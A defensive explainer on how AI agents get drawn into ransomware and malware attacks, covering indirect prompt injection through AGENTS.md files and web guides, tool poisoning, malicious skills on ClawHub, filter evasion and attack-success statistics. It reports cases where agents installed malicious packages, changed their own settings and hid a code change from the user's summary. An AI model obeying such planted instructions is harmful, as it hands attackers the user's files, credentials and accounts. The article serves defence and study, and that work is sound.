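# Securing AI agents against ransomware and malware, and limiting their access

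## What malware needs and what an AI agent is allowed to do

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running programs or sending messages. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it text and carries out the actions it requests. Malware is software that harms a computer's owner or acts against the owner's wishes. Ransomware is malware used for extortion, though the term also covers extortion through intrusions that attackers carry out by hand. *Ransomware Risk Management* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2026), guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two methods of extortion. Attackers encrypt an organisation's data and demand money to restore access, or they steal the data and demand money to keep it private. Many attackers do both.

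AI agents matter in malware attacks because of the access their owners give them. When a company gives an agent a mailbox, a file store and a way to run programs, it puts in one place much of what an intruder would otherwise have to collect step by step.

### The stages of a ransomware attack

*Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) reports that since about 2018 many criminal groups have broken into a network first and released the encrypting program only at the end. The paper covers the 2025 ransomware incidents handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, so its sample includes only Mandiant's clients. The attacks go through roughly the same stages: entry, running code, stealing credentials, moving to other machines, disabling backups, stealing or encrypting data, and demanding payment.

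A third of the intrusions began, or probably began, with a software flaw, most often in the firewalls and virtual private networks that stand between a company and the internet. In 21% of the cases with a known entry route, the attackers logged in with a stolen credential (a password, key or token). Others guessed passwords, which one group kept doing for nearly a year, or bought advertisements that led to fake copies of common administration tools. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which also draws on Mandiant's 2025 cases, lists access already gained by an earlier intruder as the top route, at 30% of ransomware operations. Some of the same break-ins are probably classified differently in the two counts, since the earlier intruder also had to get in somehow. Across all kinds of intrusion, the median time between first entry and the hand-over to a second group fell from more than eight hours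 in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so defenders can hardly count on a pause between the two.

Once inside, attackers need to run their own code on the machine and keep it running. Some installed backdoors, programs that give an outsider lasting access. Many relied on tools that administrators also use, such as commercial remote-support programs and the Windows feature that starts programs on a schedule.

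The attackers then looked for credentials. Much of the rest of the attack depends on this step, because an account with high privileges can switch off antivirus software, delete backups and put ransomware on machines across the network. They took passwords from Windows memory, browsers, password managers and backup software. In one case they probably read a plain-text password off a firewall, and the same password opened an administrator's account. Valid accounts make it easy to move between machines, and in about 85% of the intrusions the attackers did this through Remote Desktop, the standard Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely.

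Kutscher calls the next stage "recovery denial". Ransomware groups targeted backup systems, the identity services that manage a company's accounts, and the software that hosts many virtual machines on one physical server, where encrypting once can stop them all. A victim without working backups has to pay the ransom or rebuild its systems.

Theft usually comes before encryption. Sadayappan and colleagues found confirmed or suspected data theft in 77% of the 2025 intrusions, up from 57% a year earlier. The attackers often moved the stolen files out through ordinary file-synchronisation programs and cloud storage. Some attackers did not use ransomware for the encryption. In one incident they used BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, on more than 200 machines. Attackers then demand payment. The security company Sophos put the average demand at $1.34 million in 2025, down from $2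 million. If a victim refuses to negotiate, the attackers may publish its name and files on a public leak site.

Attackers need little specialized software. They do much of their work with legitimate programs running under valid accounts. An AI agent is also a legitimate program running under a valid account.

### One pass through the agent loop

InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop: it takes the user's input and has the model produce either a request for a tool or a reply. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give an everyday case. A user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. The work goes roughly like this:

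1. The harness assembles a text from the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns more text. This can be an answer for the user or a tool call, which is one action that the model asks the harness to perform, with its arguments. Here it asks for a search of the mailbox.
3. The harness runs the search, with whatever permissions it has.
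4. The harness adds the result, in this case the messages themselves, to the text and sends the whole back to the model, which asks for the next action or finishes.

The model can act on a mailbox or disk only by writing a request that ordinary software carries out. A rule in the harness or the operating system therefore holds no matter what the model writes, provided the rule covers every way of taking the action. An access limit is a rule of this kind that restricts what the agent can read, change, run or contact.

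The prompt also lengthens as the conversation goes on, and an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. An email the agent opens at step three is still in the model's input at step thirty, unless the harness has removed it to save space.

### Why a model mistakes data for instructions

Those emails came from other people, and any of them could contain instructions to the agent. In this attack, called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. Without any access to the recruiter's system, a candidate hides text in a CV that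 tells the model to approve it.

The SQL injection mentioned in the title is an older attack, in which someone types a database command into a form on a website and the database runs it. Programmers can fully prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never reads the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user, or mark outside text as data. David C thinks these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, and that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

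This argument is based on how models work, not on measurements, so it doesn't show how rarely a well-trained model might fall for an attack. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a low failure rate offers little reassurance, because a guard that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still allows 1%, and attackers can search for wording that gets through. Even an unskilled attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

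An agent would not work if its model ignored every instruction that did not come from its user. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent whose user asks for a summary of one entry in a project's issue tracker. The agent reads the entry, sees that it depends on a second one, and summarises both, which is what a sensible user would want. Tool documentation also has to change an agent's behaviour, or the agent could not learn to use the tool. These useful instructions differ from an attack in where they come from and how far they take the agent from the user's task, but current agents have no good way to establish an instruction's source.

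### The confused deputy

The resulting problem is older than language models. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into a working program, and could name a file to receive debugging output. UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain what went wrong. The compiler also kept a billing file, which it could write to and customers could not. A customer named the billing file as the debugging output file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, found that it did, and let it overwrite the bills.

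The compiler had both its own permissions and the customer's, and it used its own on the customer's behalf, so no one had to bypass a permission check. A confused deputy is any program with legitimate access that an outsider tricks into misusing that access.

An engineer can fix the compiler, for instance by making it use only the customer's rights when it writes to a file the customer named. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no equivalent fix exists for a program that cannot reliably tell whose request it is reading. At worst, a prompt injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, so the potential damage depends on which tools the agent has.

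### Least privilege and reach

Least privilege is the principle that a program should get only the access its current task needs. Souppaya and colleagues include this common security advice among their basic ransomware tips, recommending that organisations periodically check that each account has only the necessary access.

Ordinary software, such as a phone app, does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance and a reviewer can compare the list with the code. An agent's task isn't known until the user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in a project tracker saying that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the tracker or the user's browser session. If the user next asks for a summary of the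 issue, the agent needs to read it but no longer needs to write. A person or a program has to work out the new policy, and by then the text the agent is working from may already include an outsider's words. Owners also always have a reason to grant broad access, since an agent with more access can finish more tasks.

Suppose an agent has access to a user's mail, files and shell, the program that runs typed commands. The user asks it to collect the totals of this month's invoices in a spreadsheet, so it needs to read some messages and write one file. Its reach, meaning everything it can read, change or contact by using its permissions separately or together, is far larger. Through the shell, it can start almost any program that the user can. If the user's folders hold saved passwords or keys, it can read them and log in to other systems. It can also combine its file and mail access to send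 documents out of the company, which neither permission would allow alone.

Now one of the invoices comes from a stranger and contains an instruction for the agent. The email provides the entry point for a ransomware attack. For the later stages, the shell can run code, the user's folders can supply credentials, and the mail account or the shell's network connection can carry data out. The attacker doesn't need to find a software flaw or install a backdoor, but the attack works only if the model obeys the instruction and no access limit blocks the tool calls that follow.

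An agent on an ordinary employee's account usually lacks administrator rights, which attackers would still have to obtain to encrypt a whole network. An agent that can only read one folder is of very little use to them. Kutscher reports that a credential stealer called QUIETVAULT checked machines it had already infected for AI command-line tools, then ran prepared prompts through them to search for configuration files. Kutscher judged that AI was not the direct cause of breaches in 2025, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures.

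### Three meanings of "secured"

Calling an agent "secured" may mean that an attack cannot start, that an attack cannot reach much, or that the owner can undo its damage. These are separate claims, and each defence in the following sections should be judged on all three.

The NIST tips fall into similar groups. Staff training, prompt software updates and a list of permitted programs are meant to keep ransomware from starting. Using ordinary accounts instead of administrator accounts, and regularly checking who has access to what, makes it harder for ransomware to spread. Backups kept separate from the rest of the network, with restoration tested beforehand, make recovery possible. NIST gives detection its own heading, but detection mostly limits spread, since an attack stopped after a minute reaches fewer machines than one that runs overnight.

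Stopping an attack on an agent before it starts would mean ensuring that outside text never produces a harmful tool call. If David C is right about how models work, nobody can promise that, so the other two claims matter more for agents than for a program with a known flaw and a patch.

Nearly half of ransomware victims could restore their data from backup in 2024, up from about 28% in 2023 and 11% in 2022, according to figures that Sadayappan and colleagues cite from the security research group Unit 42. Backups can replace data that attackers encrypted or deleted, but they can't undo data theft, which occurred or probably occurred in 77% of the Mandiant cases.

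The same agent can be secure in one respect and exposed in another. If an agent can read confidential files and send mail but cannot alter any files, an attacker cannot use it to encrypt them. The attacker can still use it to leak a customer list, and backups cannot undo a leak. An agent with full write access to a shared drive but no outside connection has no obvious way to leak the list, though it can destroy it in seconds. The company can restore the list the same day if the agent's credentials do not also give access to the backups.

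## How text read by an agent leads to malware being run

An attacker who wants to use an agent's access has to get text to its model, and the simplest way is to leave the text somewhere the agent will look. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never takes part in the conversation between the user and the model. The attacker's instructions can be in a web page, email, shared document, database record, add-on or tool description. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues, who described the attack in 2023, and Liu and colleagues with introducing and systematising the idea.

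### From a planted line to a running program

Coding agents, which write and run code on a developer's computer, offer the most direct route from text to malware because running programs is part of their normal work. Suppose a developer asks one to set up a project from the internet. The agent opens the project's files, and the harness adds their contents to the model's input. One file lists a required package, which is a bundle of ready-made code from a public registry. Most projects need packages, so the model issues a command to install it, and the harness runs the command with the developer's permissions. Installing a package can run code from it. If the package is malicious, the attacker now has a program on the machine and no longer needs the model.

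A single mistake at a step that looks routine is enough for an agent to run malware. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, which describes research the company presented in August 2025, gives an example with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor's safeguards blocked a malicious command that the researchers had planted in a project's issue tracker, but the agent installed a malicious package from a proposed change to a project, and the hidden code ran during the installation.

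In June 2026 Mozilla's 0DIN team got a similar result with a project that contained no obviously malicious code. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*, routine setup steps led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fetch a program from elsewhere and run it. The program gave the testers a command line on the developer's machine.

An agent can be tricked into running malware even when its task is to look for security problems. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, tested agents by having them check an outsider's code for security flaws. They spread instructions through the source code of a library, and the agents that reviewed it ran the attackers' program. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you* lists the models tested as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5,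 in Claude Code and in OpenAI's Codex. Both products were in a mode that lets the agent approve its own commands, and a person who had to approve each command might have stopped the attack. Milanov and Khlaaf want governments to reconsider using such agents to defend critical infrastructure. Their demonstration shows that the attack can work on fairly recent models, but not how often it works.

Text can lead an agent to malware even when no attacker planted it. Many websites now publish a plain-text guide for AI agents, and some of these guides recommend packages that don't exist, because of a copying error, a renamed project or text that a model made up. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a check of 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. The researchers found that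 guides on 120 of them pointed to package names or domains that nobody had registered. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* reports 227 such instructions.

The researchers registered some of the package names and uploaded harmless code that only sent them a signal when it ran. The first signal came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The agents that installed the code included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Because the signals came from working company networks, they are stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration, but they don't indicate how many agents read the same guides and installed nothing. Mondo reports that a stranger registered an unclaimed name from the guide at clerk.com and used it to distribute real malware. Clerk has fixed the guide, and nobody knows whether the malware infected anyone. A filter that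 searches for hostile instructions would probably have let these guides through, since the companies had published them in good faith.

### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a malicious package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The planted instruction to install it came from a text file named AGENTS.md in the user's Downloads folder, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). The campaign behind the package had gone unnoticed for about two years.

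Developers put a file with this name in a project folder to tell coding agents how to work on the project, such as which tools to use and how to run the tests. Agents treat the contents as trusted instructions. Google Cloud warns that such files matter for security even when they contain no exploit code, because they influence which tools an agent uses and what it does automatically.

The Downloads folder matters because a website can save a file there without the user's click or permission. An operating system asks for confirmation before it runs a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't trigger this request. The news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration of this step and received a harmless file, according to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*. Nobody knows how the customer's file got onto the computer, so a website is only a plausible source.

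Two Forever researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, then reproduced the attack on Codex, the product the file was aimed at. Codex ignores an AGENTS.md file in a folder it doesn't trust, but it already trusts Downloads if the user has worked there before. When the researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it a task, it changed its own settings and installed the package before starting the task. They report that the attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts replaced the malware with a harmless program that opens a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The new settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, also runs the attacker's command. An intruder would normally have to install a backdoor to get the same lasting access.

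The researchers found that Codex refuses a short request to install a package. The planted file got through partly because it was long and read like a dull set of engineering guidelines.

Weizman and Samet wrote their own file for Claude Code, and a different kind of attack worked. The file presents a small settings change as setting the address of a company's internal gateway. Once Claude Code makes the change, it sends its requests to a server the attacker controls, along with the token that keeps the user logged in. Weizman and Samet reused a captured token to take over the account without running any code on the victim's machine. The attacker's server can also answer in place of the model, and the harness then carries out the attacker's tool calls as if the model had requested them.

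Help Net Security quotes the researchers as saying that Claude Code made the settings change about 50% of the time, and adds that they ran code within the same session in about a fifth of tests. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) instead gives 50% as the rate for running remote code. Help Net Security's version is probably right, because it quotes the researchers directly and gives a separate figure for running code. Neither figure can be used to rank the two products, because they were tested with different files that had different aims. Forever also has an interest in the result, since its software monitors agents.

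The attack depends on people running a coding agent in their Downloads folder, which seems common, at least among Forever's customers. About half of them do so at least sometimes, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions that started there. About a quarter of agent sessions open a browser, so an agent could itself visit the page that delivers the file.

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch. Each component worked as intended when the browser saved a file to its usual location and the agent followed the instruction file in its folder. The companies could still change the design, for example by making the harness ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder or ask the user before loading a new one. That would close only one route, because the same file would work just as well in a project that a developer had copied from a stranger. Waizman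 (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, found that Codex, when run without a person present, followed planted instructions in a project's file before starting on the user's request.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a related attack, in which a malicious package writes its own AGENTS.md file. The file makes Codex add a five-minute delay to a program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI concluded that the attack added little to the risk of a malicious package. That is reasonable when the attacker can already run code on the machine, but it doesn't apply to the Downloads folder, where the attacker may start with only a web page.

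For now, users have to protect themselves. The researchers advise them to keep coding agents out of the Downloads folder and to read any instruction file someone else wrote before letting an agent read it. They also recommend leaving on approval prompts and the sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can access. Anyone who finds a planted file should replace the login token and treat any computer that installed function-color as compromised.

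### How often planted instructions work

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) provides the first large count of planted instructions on the public web. It counts pages that contain instructions for AI systems, but an agent that reads such a page may not follow them. Chu therefore misdescribes the paper as a study of live deployments that confirms the attack is common in production.

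Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight addresses in every million. Searches of two other services raised the total to about 15,400 instructions. Site operators had written four-fifths of those in the web archive. The most common wording is a command for a model to return random numbers, and many others are meant to protect a site's content, detect AI visitors or improve someone's reputation. Installing malware is not among the main purposes. However, a search for stock phrases finds only crude injections and could easily miss a file like the one in the Downloads folder, which passed for a set of engineering guidelines.

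The researchers also tested whether the instructions worked by having 13 models summarise web pages in 5,200 trials. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its markup (the codes that label its headings, comments and other parts), compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Summarising a page is a mild test because the model has no tools to misuse. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, tests whether a tool-using agent follows instructions planted in the data it reads. It does not cover coding agents or agents that operate a screen. Chu reports attack success rates above 60% on two similar benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench. Chu also cites work by Maloyan and colleagues that found rates of 50% to 80% against coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor.

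Those numbers look very different from the results of a public contest that the company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 people attacked 13 models, including members of the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents with specialised tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a screen. Each scenario had an ordinary user's task, one place where the contestant could insert text, and a harmful action for the agent to take. In one, an agent checking for urgent mail had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read. In another, a coding agent assigned to fix a bug had to add a backdoor. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final message to the user also had to give no sign of what it had done.

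Contestants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's capability was only weakly related to its resistance to the attacks.

Attackers in the contest saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the 3.2% also counts every draft that a contestant tried and dropped, which lowers the rate. Contestants formally submitted 67,634 attempts for judging, and about 13% of those succeeded. That figure is biased upward, because contestants had already seen the agent's response when they decided to submit.

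Much of the gap between 3% and 80% probably comes from what each study counts as an attempt. An average over hundreds of thousands of attempts, many by beginners, is a poor guide to how often a text will work once an attacker has tested it on the product. Forever's file reportedly worked on Codex more than 90% of the time in October 2026, months after the contest's results came out. For malware, the success rate of the best available text matters more than the average, because an attacker can test texts on a private copy of the agent before using one on anyone.

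### What training, delimiters and filters change

Developers have three main defences inside the model or right beside it, all meant to prevent an attack from starting. If one fails, the agent can still access everything it could before, and stolen or deleted data is no easier to recover.

Training changes how likely the model is to follow a planted instruction. The developer shows it examples in which outside text contains orders and rewards it for carrying on with the user's task. Chu writes that safety training in general makes refusals more likely but does little to protect against inputs that an attacker has optimised by computer or inputs unlike the training data. Training may account for some of the seventeen-fold difference between the best and worst models in the contest, although the contest wasn't designed to separate causes. Training may also explain why Codex refuses a blunt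 request to install a package but accepts the same request inside a long document.

Delimiters are marks that show the model where outside text begins and ends. A stronger version, StruQ, gives the developer's instructions and the outside data separate input channels. Chu reports that it substantially reduced successful injections in controlled tests. In web-page trials by Khodayari and colleagues, models also complied with injected instructions less often when markup showed them which part of the page a sentence came from. This only suggests that cues about structure affect a model's behaviour, because page markup isn't a security feature and an attacker who writes the page also writes the markup.

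Chu and David C disagree about how much marking untrusted text can protect an agent. Chu attributes nearly all attacks through tools to harnesses adding tool results to the model's input without marking them as untrusted. David C, whose argument for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre appeared in the previous section, doubts that a mark can create a boundary that the model doesn't have. They can both be partly right. A mark makes an attack less likely to succeed if only the model reads it, but ordinary software can also use the mark to block an action, whatever the model writes.

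The AGENTS.md case doesn't fit either account well. The harness loaded the file as trusted instructions by design, as it does with every file of that name in a trusted folder. Even a model perfectly trained to put trusted instructions ahead of outside data could therefore have installed the package.

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that inspects text before the main model reads it or inspects a tool call before the harness runs it. Chu points out that filters on the user's messages miss an indirect injection, which arrives later, inside the result of a tool call. Filters on those results catch known patterns and strange-looking text, but they more often miss fluent writing that resembles the rest of the document.

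Simple filters also raise false alarms. The phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues worked much like one, and only 15,387 of its 31,206 matches were instructions for a machine. Many of the others came from tutorials, source code and articles about prompt injection, so a company's security staff would probably be the first to notice if every match were blocked. Such a block would have stopped slightly more harmless passages than real instructions.

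Command filters can also fail when they check a command as the model wrote it, because the shell may rewrite the text before running it. The computer then runs something the filter didn't approve. An opinion piece published by O'Reilly recounts how the security company Adversa AI got past the filters of 10 out of 11 open-source coding agents this way.

Defenders often test such measures against a fixed list of known attacks, which makes the measures look better than they are. A score of zero on the list is good evidence that a defence stops those attacks, but weak evidence that it stops adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, which found that adaptive attacks easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Dziemian and colleagues think fixed benchmarks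 have the same problem, because these keep testing old attacks on old models, and they plan to repeat the contest with new scenarios and models.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, the 63% given in the previous section. The table adds the lowest and highest rates from the contest.

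| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed for at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% | 139 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 69 |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 8 |

An attacker needs about seventeen times as many attempts against the best model in the contest as against the worst. This difference is useful if each attempt costs money or risks discovery, but much less so if the attacker can send a thousand emails for almost nothing, or leave one file on a web page where every visiting agent is a new attempt.

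Real attempts are rarely independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can overstate or understate the danger, depending on why they are not. If a filter recognises a certain text every time, sending it repeatedly gains nothing. In the extreme case, 1% of texts always work and the rest never do, so an attacker who keeps sending the same text has a 1% chance of success, however many attempts they make. The contest results suggest some unevenness of this kind, as contestants found no successful attack for certain combinations of model and scenario. For those combinations, a calculation from the model's average rate would overstate the danger.

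An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts, because the chance of success goes up with each try. Dziemian and colleagues didn't see this in the totals, where successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. But those totals combine people of very different skill who moved between models and scenarios, so they could hide a good deal of individual learning. Defenders can learn too. If a few failed attempts raise an alarm and someone removes the malicious email from every mailbox, the attacker gets fewer than a hundred tries.

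Attacks that transfer from one agent to another can compromise many companies at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on an earlier contest, found that successful attacks transferred widely, and Dziemian and colleagues identified strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and several families of models. An attacker might send the same file to a hundred companies that use the same agent with the same settings, with a 1% chance of the file working at each company. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker will most likely get into two companies or fewer. If the agents all react to the file in the same way, there is a 99% chance that the attacker gets into none of the companies and a 1% chance that the attacker gets into all of them. The expected number of victims is one in both cases, but a security team that has prepared for one infected company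 at a time is not ready for a hundred.

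## Malicious add-ons and infections that spread between agents

Instructions planted in an email or web page work only if an agent reads them and the model follows them. An attacker who publishes an add-on is more likely to succeed, because users install it on purpose and the harness passes the add-on's instructions to the model as legitimate guidance. Many add-ons also contain code, which can do damage even if the model doesn't follow the instructions.

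### When an add-on gets the agent's permissions

A skill is an installable package of instructions, often with code, that adds to what an agent can do, such as editing slides. According to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the harness reads a skill's name and description at the start of a session, the model gets the full instructions when a user's request matches the description, and the agent then runs any code they call for. The user decides to trust the publisher when installing the skill, but its code may not run until weeks later.

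Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that installing a skill typically gives it the user's full privileges on the machine, with little scrutiny or confirmation. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill's authority from the agent's. A malicious skill can therefore use the agent's files, shell and logged-in accounts without exploiting a software flaw.

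The harmful part can be hard to see even for someone who reads every file. *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill presented as a tool for diagnosing remote-access problems. Its instructions have the agent bundle diagnostic files. A settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle and gives an upload address, and a script sends everything there. Each file on its own looks like ordinary technical support.

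An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The server's operator writes a description of each tool, and the harness gives the model these descriptions to show which tools are available. A hostile operator can hide instructions in a description, an attack called tool poisoning. The model reads these instructions as soon as the harness loads the list, even if the user never needs that tool, and they can affect how the model uses other tools. Some servers run on the operator's computers and receive only what the agent sends them, but others run on the user's machine and have the user's permissions once the harness starts them.

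Users who install a software package trust its publisher and the publishers of everything it depends on. The code can run during installation. In August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing credential to release malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building JavaScript projects. The installation script looked for AI command-line tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on the victim's machine. If it found one, it ran the tool with approval prompts switched off and had it search for files worth stealing. The malware then posted stolen credentials in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts.

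The Nx attack had real victims, but the attackers didn't need an agent to get in. Their code already had the user's permissions and used the agents as search tools, much as the QUIETVAULT credential stealer did in Mandiant's 2025 cases. A request in plain English may also be harder for antivirus software to recognise than a conventional search program.

Model files can carry code too. Many older ones use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding the saved data. A program that loads a pickle file follows those instructions, so whoever made the file can run code with that program's permissions. If an agent downloads a model to test it, the user is trusting the uploader as soon as the agent loads the file.

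### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The largest known wave of malicious skills targeted OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes more than 230 that appeared on ClawHub, OpenClaw's official registry, and on GitHub between 27 January and 1 February 2026. The attackers disguised them as cryptocurrency trading systems and social media tools, and used the documentation to persuade users to download malware.

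Malicious skills usually listed a program that they falsely claimed to need. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found such a fake requirement in 86% of them, often a program called openclaw-agent. A person might follow the installation instructions, or the agent might read them and install the program itself.

The security company Acronis later counted more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*. The skills installed trojans, cryptocurrency miners and programs that steal information. SecurityWeek reports that they came from 13 developer accounts, one of which published 334 and another 199. Blocking those two accounts early would have kept out more than 90% of the skills.

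Other companies' counts are higher. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco figure of over 800 malicious skills from one campaign, roughly 20% of ClawHub at the time, and Guo and colleagues cite a count of 1,184 by the Chinese security company Antiy. These figures can't be added because they probably include many of the same skills. At least one account appears in several investigations. OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills target openclaw users* attributes almost 7,000 downloads to that account and reports that its skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub. Some of those downloads may have come from researchers or automated programs, so the number of infected computers is unknown.

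Acronis also found malware on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, disguised as models, datasets and AI applications. VPN Central's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* reports that attackers used repositories there to store parts of multi-stage infections for Windows, Linux and Android. The attackers seem to have used the site mainly to host downloads under a trusted name. Avoiding pickle files would not have protected users from malware that didn't need to be loaded as a model.

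None of these reports shows a criminal group using a skill to deploy ransomware. Cato CTRL, the research team of the security company Cato Networks, demonstrated that it could be done. Liu and colleagues correctly call this a demonstration but elsewhere list it among real-world incidents. The test shows that the method works, but it doesn't show how often criminals use it.

### How many add-ons are malicious

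Several research groups have scanned whole registries. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, using a language model to help judge the written instructions. They ran the 4,287 flagged skills in isolated containers with fake credentials, where 762 behaved suspiciously, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious.

Wang and colleagues traced how data moves between a skill's instructions, settings and code. Their tool flagged 620 of 150,108 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 of them. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills, confirmed by hand, from a scan of ClawHub and the 100 most used skills on another site.

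*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) covers four registries of MCP servers, and *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes live tests of MCP servers that anyone on the internet could reach.

| Scan | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from two registries | Pattern search, test runs, manual review | 157 malicious (0.16%) |
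| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 skills from seven registries | Analysis across code and instructions, manual review | 400 malicious (0.27%) |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | ClawHub and 100 popular skills | Automated scan, partial manual review | 76 malicious |
| *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* | About 31,000 entries from four MCP registries | Automated analysis | 833 vulnerable servers, 18 with suspicious descriptions |
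| *Exposed by Design* | 414 MCP servers | Live tests in July 2026 | 47 with tool-poisoning findings |

The two largest scans found that well under 1% of skills were malicious, while Cisco's figure for ClawHub is about 20%. Both can be right, because Liu and colleagues searched registries that automatically list skills from all over GitHub, while ClawHub was a few weeks old when attackers began uploading skills in bulk. A user's chance of installing malware depends on which skills people choose, so neither percentage measures it.

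Liu and colleagues treat their count as a minimum. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, and when they re-examined 413 of the unconfirmed suspects, 93% contained code that waited for a condition the test never met. They don't classify this code as malicious, and ordinary programs also wait for conditions. But if even a tenth of all the unconfirmed suspects were attacks, the true total would be more than three times their count.

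Confirmed cases are also easy to confuse with scanner alerts. Wang and colleagues report that the security company Snyk found 1,467 malicious payloads on ClawHub, but Guo and colleagues put Snyk's confirmed total at 76 among 3,984 skills. The larger number probably includes skills that a scanner flagged but nobody checked.

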